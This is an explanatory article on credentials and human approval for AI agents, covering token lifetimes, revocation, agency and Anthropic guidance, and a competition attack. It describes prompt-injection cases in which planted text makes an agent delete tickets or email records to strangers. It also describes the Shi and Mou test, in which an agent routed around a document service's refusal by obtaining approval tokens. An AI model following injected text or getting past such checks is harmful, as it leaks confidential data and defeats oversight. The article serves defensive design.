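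Some thieves evidently keep credentials for later. Google's researchers also found an exposed server where an attacker organized and checked stolen secrets. Biometric Update reports that there were more than 23,800, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services. Such a collection is much less useful if most of the credentials expire within the hour.

### Harm in the first seconds of a valid token

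The main objection to relying on short token lifetimes is that a hijacked agent can misuse its own valid token immediately, as with the injected request for salary messages. If planted text makes the ticket agent delete one ticket per second, the agent can delete 3,600 tickets with a 60-minute token, 300 with a five-minute token and 30 with a 30-second token. These limits hold only if the agent's software doesn't renew the token, but it normally does. Even a 30-second token lasts long enough for a single harmful action, such as making a large payment or sending a confidential file to a stranger.

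This objection applies most strongly to the maximum lifetimes for high-risk actions. Cruz gives deletion the shortest maximum, ten minutes, but an agent can empty a ticket queue in that time. If an agent should never delete tickets, limiting it to ten minutes at a time does not make it safer.

Defenders of short lifetimes can reply that expiry is meant to limit later reuse. A token left in a log is more dangerous if it can delete data or make payments than if it can only read, so it makes sense for it to expire sooner.

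A deletion token should expire sooner than a reading token, but that doesn't mean a short enough lifetime makes it safe for an agent to hold a deletion token while it reads mail from strangers.

The better parts of these proposals restrict what a token can do as well as how long it lasts. The payment token that Louck and colleagues describe covers only payments the user has approved, so a thief who used it first could only pay for the user's own hotel, flight and taxi. If each payment could also be made only once, the token would be fairly safe even with a one-hour lifetime. A five-minute token that allowed any payment to anyone would be far more dangerous if a thief stole it or the agent were hijacked.

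AAP tokens can also require a person's approval for publishing or paying, and can cap the number of requests. The draft's example allows 50 web searches an hour, but the count resets at the start of each clock hour. An agent with a ten-minute token issued at 9:55 could therefore make 50 searches before 10:00 and 50 more after it. For short-lived tokens, a cap on total uses, like SafeHarness's, would be tighter.

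### Tokens that outlive the task or expire during it

A fixed lifetime can also be too short or too long, because it isn't tied to when the task ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls it "authorization decay" when permission that was right at one moment becomes outdated, excessive or unclear as a task goes on.

In the simplest case, a token stays valid after its task is finished. If the ticket agent finishes its work in 40 minutes with a 60-minute token, the token stays valid for another 20 minutes without the agent needing it. Permission can also go out of date while the agent is still working. An employee might tell it to leave complaints about one product alone because the company's lawyers are now handling them. The token was issued before that instruction, so it still permits the agent to file those complaints.

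A token can also expire too soon, in the middle of a task. Suppose the agent has created a ticket and is about to mark the email as handled when its token expires. Its software can get a new token, but the authorization server may check only the agent's identity, not what it was doing or whether anyone still wants it done. If the agent then processes the email again from the beginning, it creates a duplicate ticket. Repeating a payment this way would be worse. The software can prevent duplicates by recording each completed step and giving each request a unique ID, so that the receiving service recognizes a repeat.

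The review recommends tracking other limits and records besides the token's lifetime, such as how long the task may run, when someone approved it, when the system last checked its policies and how many actions the agent has taken. A request that is acceptable as the first step of a task may not be acceptable as the fiftieth, after the agent has delegated parts of the work to other agents. Cloudflare's model covers some of this because its credentials expire by the end of the task and each renewal rechecks the agent's permissions. An AAP token identifies its task, but a service can reject requests from a finished task only if it receives notice that the task has finished.

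Revocation can end a token's use before it expires. Under Cruz's draft, every service should reject a revoked token within 60 seconds. The authorization server has 30 seconds to notify the services, and each service has another 30 to act. If the ticket agent's software revoked the 60-minute token as soon as the work was done, the token would last at most one minute beyond the task instead of 20.

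Fast revocation also makes long token lifetimes less dangerous after a theft, if someone notices the theft. If an alert led the company to revoke a stolen 60-minute token after three minutes, the thief would lose access within four minutes of the theft. A stolen 15-minute token that nobody could revoke might keep working for the full 15 minutes.

The most reliable way to revoke a token is to have the service check it with the authorization server on every request. Gupta considers that too slow for ordinary traffic and would reserve it for actions such as bank transfers, changes to keys and administrative work. For everything else, he would revoke the refresh token and let the access token expire.

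Checking too often creates its own problem if a person has to do it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people tire of constant requests and start granting broad approvals that the system saves. An employee who had to approve every renewal of a five-minute token would be interrupted seven times during the 40-minute task.

The token and the employee's approval can expire at different times. The ticket agent could use 15-minute tokens that its software renews automatically while the approval lasts. The approval would cover this morning's complaints and end when the last one is filed. The agent would then contact an employee only if it needed more time or a permission it didn't have.

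## Government and company guidance on short-lived credentials and human approval

A token's lifetime limits how long the ticket agent can act, and requiring an employee's approval can limit what it does in that time. In May 2026, six government agencies and the AI company Anthropic published guidance that recommends short-lived credentials and human approval.

### The six agencies' recommendations

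The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

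The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, backed by its own keys or certificates. The organization should keep a list of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't on the list. Separate keys also make a leak easier to trace, as they do in build pipelines.

The agencies recommend replacing static secrets with credentials that "expire when the job is complete", but they don't specify a lifetime in minutes or hours. Under this rule, the ticket agent's 60-minute token would expire 20 minutes sooner, when the agent finishes its work. However, an agent that watches an inbox all day could still have a credential that lasts all day.

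The advice is stricter for high-impact actions. An agent should receive a credential only when it is about to take such an action, and should prove its identity again before each call. The ticket agent could read mail all morning with one credential but would need a separate one to delete a ticket.

A short credential lifetime achieves little if the system keeps relying on old permission checks. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on and, because the agent still relies on checks made when it started, can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the agencies recommend that a central service check identity and permission on every request.

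They also want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent, because an attacker who uses prompt injection to make an agent delete a record might also make it treat the deletion as routine.

For actions with moderate stakes, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners accept approval by several agents instead of a person. This could be weak protection against prompt injection, because agents that run on the same model and read the same planted text may all follow the instructions in it.

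The agencies recommend these measures but do not legally require them. They describe the guidance as general and accept no liability to anyone who relies on it. A regulator or customer could still require a company to follow it.

Some companies already give agents far more access than the agencies advise. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, access that would let Claude take down an internal Anthropic service is now routine, although the company would have rejected it a year earlier. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but a failure could do more damage as agents get more access.

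In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues against simply refusing such requests. He warns that employees who are refused will connect agents anyway, without monitoring. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this argument, but a security team can't revoke a key it doesn't know about.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic announced its own guide, *Zero Trust for AI agents*, on 27 May 2026. In zero trust security, a system checks every request, wherever it comes from, and its designers assume that an attacker is already inside. The guide is voluntary. According to a reader's notes on it, also titled *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, Anthropic offers it "not as legal, compliance, or security assurance".

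The guide sorts controls into three levels. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and quotes a sentence from the guide that uses those names. Pomerium's summary describes them like this:

| Level | Intended for | Identity and credentials | Permissions |
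|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Small or early deployments | A cryptographic identity for each agent, and short-lived tokens with a narrow scope | Fixed roles, with everything else denied |
| Enterprise | Most organizations | Managed certificates, with both sides of each connection proving their identity | Rules that consider context, and extra permissions that end after a task |
| Advanced | Regulated industries and national security | Keys held in hardware, and proof that the agent is running the expected software | A check at every action, and access that expires when the work is done |

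Pomerium, which sells access-control software, reports that Anthropic considers human approval useful at every level and essential for consequential actions. Pomerium does not mention a token lifetime in minutes or hours.

Anthropic no longer accepts static API keys even at the Foundation level, the lowest in its guidance, because an attacker who uses a model to search code will find them early. It regards even a rotated static key as a known gap, so a company whose ticket tracker accepts only static keys can't fully meet that level. The company could keep the key in a broker and give the agent short-lived tokens for the broker, but the key itself would still be long-lived.

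The guide also recommends measuring "dwell time", the time between an anomaly and a person noticing it. Dwell time is part of D in the formula for the mean exposure window, so a company that measures it can work out whether its rotation interval is short enough to help.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes the guide for naming no authors or sources and calls it a commercial. The reader's notes list references to US government standards, so the complaint about sources seems overstated. But Anthropic presents the guide as its current thinking, and the three levels are best read as expert opinion.

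### Whether expiry makes theft impossible or only tedious

Anthropic suggests judging every control by whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message only slow an attacker down. Anthropic doesn't want companies to rely on them because it expects attackers' AI agents to have "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost". According to Sprinto, which sells compliance software, the controls that pass the test include credentials tied to hardware and tokens that expire.

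Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, argues that short-lived bearer tokens fail the test in Anthropic's guide. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, concludes that expiry makes theft "tedious, not impossible", because a thief can still use a stolen token before it expires. He wants agents to sign each request with a private key that never leaves them. He notes that the guide doesn't mention sender-constrained tokens and reserves hardware-bound credentials for its top level.

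*Agent identity standardisation efforts* strongly recommends Hardt's critique, though Hardt has a stake in the question because he is developing an alternative. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an Internet-Draft, describes a system in which an agent proves possession of its key on every request.

Whether Hardt is right depends on the attack. If an attacker finds yesterday's one-hour token in a log, expiry has already made it unusable, which a rate limit doesn't do. Hardt is right about a program that tries each stolen token within seconds, though signed requests don't prevent misuse through the agent itself.

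The table applies Anthropic's test to three attacks, taking each control by itself and assuming that it works as designed:

| Attack | Short-lived bearer token | Token tied to a hardware key | Permission for one exact action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds an old token in a log | Impossible after expiry | Impossible without the hardware | Possible for that action, if nobody has used the token |
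| A program copies a token and uses it at once | Possible | Impossible from another machine | Possible, but only for that action |
| Planted text makes the agent send records to a stranger | Possible | Possible | Impossible, unless someone approved that recipient |

A company can combine these controls, as Silverlock's model for Cloudflare does with short lifetimes and sender-constrained tokens. But many services accept only bearer tokens, and a short lifetime may be the best protection available to their customers. Making an attack more tedious also has some value, because attackers pay for their agents' computing and may choose an easier target.

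Hardt's other objection is that Anthropic's framework gives an agent permission to use a tool and leaves a separate filter to check each call for suspicious details. Hardt wants the permission itself to specify the allowed details, as PAuth's payment rules do. For example, an agent might have permission to pay one named person up to $3,000, once, before Friday.

### How to approve one exact action

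Human approval can be just as specific. Suppose a customer asks for a copy of her complaint, and the ticket agent proposes to email her ticket 4182:

1. The program around the model builds the complete request, including the ticket number and the recipient's address.
2. A page outside the agent shows an employee the operation, the ticket and the recipient. It takes these from the request itself, not from the model's description of it.
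3. The employee approves the request with a login that the agent can't use.
4. An approval service issues a token for that request alone. The token works once and expires after two minutes.
5. The service that sends the email compares the token with the request it receives, and refuses if the operation, ticket or recipient differs.

The second step protects the employee from a misleading summary, since planted text could make the model describe a stranger's address as the customer's. The third step is especially important for an agent that works in the employee's own browser, because a hijacked agent there might be able to click "approve" itself.

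The two minutes start when the employee approves the request, so a long wait for approval doesn't extend the permission. If a colleague adds a private note to the ticket within those two minutes, though, the customer would receive the note too. The token can prevent this by including a fingerprint of the ticket's contents, so that any change requires a new approval.

An exact approval can still be a mistake. If the person asking for the complaint is an impostor, the employee may approve sending it to the wrong person. The approval page could help by showing whether the recipient's address matches the one on the original complaint.

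### A test of approval tokens that were too general

In *When Approval Becomes Execution*, Shi and Mou (2026) show what can happen when a service accepts an approval without checking what it covers. They entered a competition to attack agents in a simulated office with a document service and an approval service. They could write the agent's task and give it a short file of extra instructions, but they couldn't alter the model or the services.

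The attack looked like routine office work and involved no forged token or instruction to ignore a rule. The agent asked for a confidential document, and the document service refused, indicating that the request needed authorization. The agent then requested a token from the approval service, received one and used it to get the document.

The attack worked on all three of its targets in the competition, which were to read a top-secret document, send that document to another address and read a confidential workforce plan. Shi and Mou then ran 23 more experiments on their own copy of the environment:

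| Version of the attack | Runs | Agent obtained and used a token | Target action succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| One of four parts removed or reduced, three runs each | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Tasks that didn't involve documents | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The original attack failed in only one run, when the agent used its token with the document service but then retrieved an access log instead of exporting the document. No security check blocked the attack in that run.

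The four parts included the businesslike wording and the suggestion to request an approval. The attack still worked when any one of them was removed, so Shi and Mou attribute its success mainly to how the services handled tokens. That seems likely, but three runs per version can't rule out large differences between versions. A version that worked only 40% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 6% of the time. The attacker also wrote the agent's task, which gave them much more control than someone who can only email a support inbox would have.

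Shi and Mou say an approval should specify the requester, approver, resource, action, recipient and purpose. The tokens in their test named an approver and a broad type of resource. The records include no check that the approver had authority over the document or that the approval matched the agent's exact request. A shorter token lifetime would have made little difference, because the agent used each token almost immediately.

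They recommend that the document service check all six details and the token's expiry, but they didn't test this defence. A more specific token might not be enough by itself. If the approval service grants every request, the agent can ask for a token that names the right document and recipient. The service also has to confirm that someone with authority over that document agreed.

Purpose is the hardest of the six to check, since software can't easily verify that a "compliance review" is real. Shi and Mou also suggest that agents consider whether a request is appropriate before using an approval token. That could catch some mistakes, but a hijacked agent may skip this step, so the document service needs to enforce its own check.

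### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. *Agent identity standardisation efforts* warns that people who approve permissions without knowing what the agent is doing end up "saying yes to everything and revoking nothing". There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with agents. Users approve 93% of requests from Anthropic's coding agent, but that figure doesn't show how many they read.

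Careful reading is hard to sustain when requests are frequent and few are harmful. In a hypothetical case, if the ticket agent handles 100 complaints a day and asks for approval three times per complaint, an employee who spends 20 seconds on each request needs 100 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the employee sees one about every 33 working days. An employee who approved everything without looking would be right 99.99% of the time, and so would have little warning of their own carelessness.

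If the agent asked only five times a day, the employee could spend two minutes on each request and finish in ten. The company would then have to make sure that those five included the harmful requests. The six agencies recommend classifying actions by their impact, how probable that impact is and whether someone can reverse it.

Under that approach, the agent could create tickets without approval because staff can easily remove a bad one. If it never needs to delete tickets, the company should remove that permission instead of asking an employee to approve each deletion. If it does need to delete them, the tracker could keep deleted tickets for 30 days so that staff can restore them. Nobody can reliably recall an email after it reaches a stranger, so the employee's attention is better spent reviewing emails that would send customer records to a new address.

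Approving several actions together also reduces interruptions. An employee could approve 20 replies at once if the page listed each message and recipient and the token covered only those 20. A general approval to "send today's replies" would repeat the weakness in Shi and Mou's test. Even with an exact list, people may skim the later messages.

An attacker can also create fatigue deliberately, for example by planting text that makes the agent reword a refused request until someone approves it. The company can prevent this by treating a refusal as final for that run. The agencies also recommend prioritizing review of actions that people have refused, since a refused request to email records to a stranger may be the first sign of an injection.

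A company can test whether its employees read approval requests by occasionally adding a harmless fake one that they should refuse. If they approve half of the fakes, the company needs a fixed limit on that type of action, such as a rule that the agent can email only the person who wrote in.
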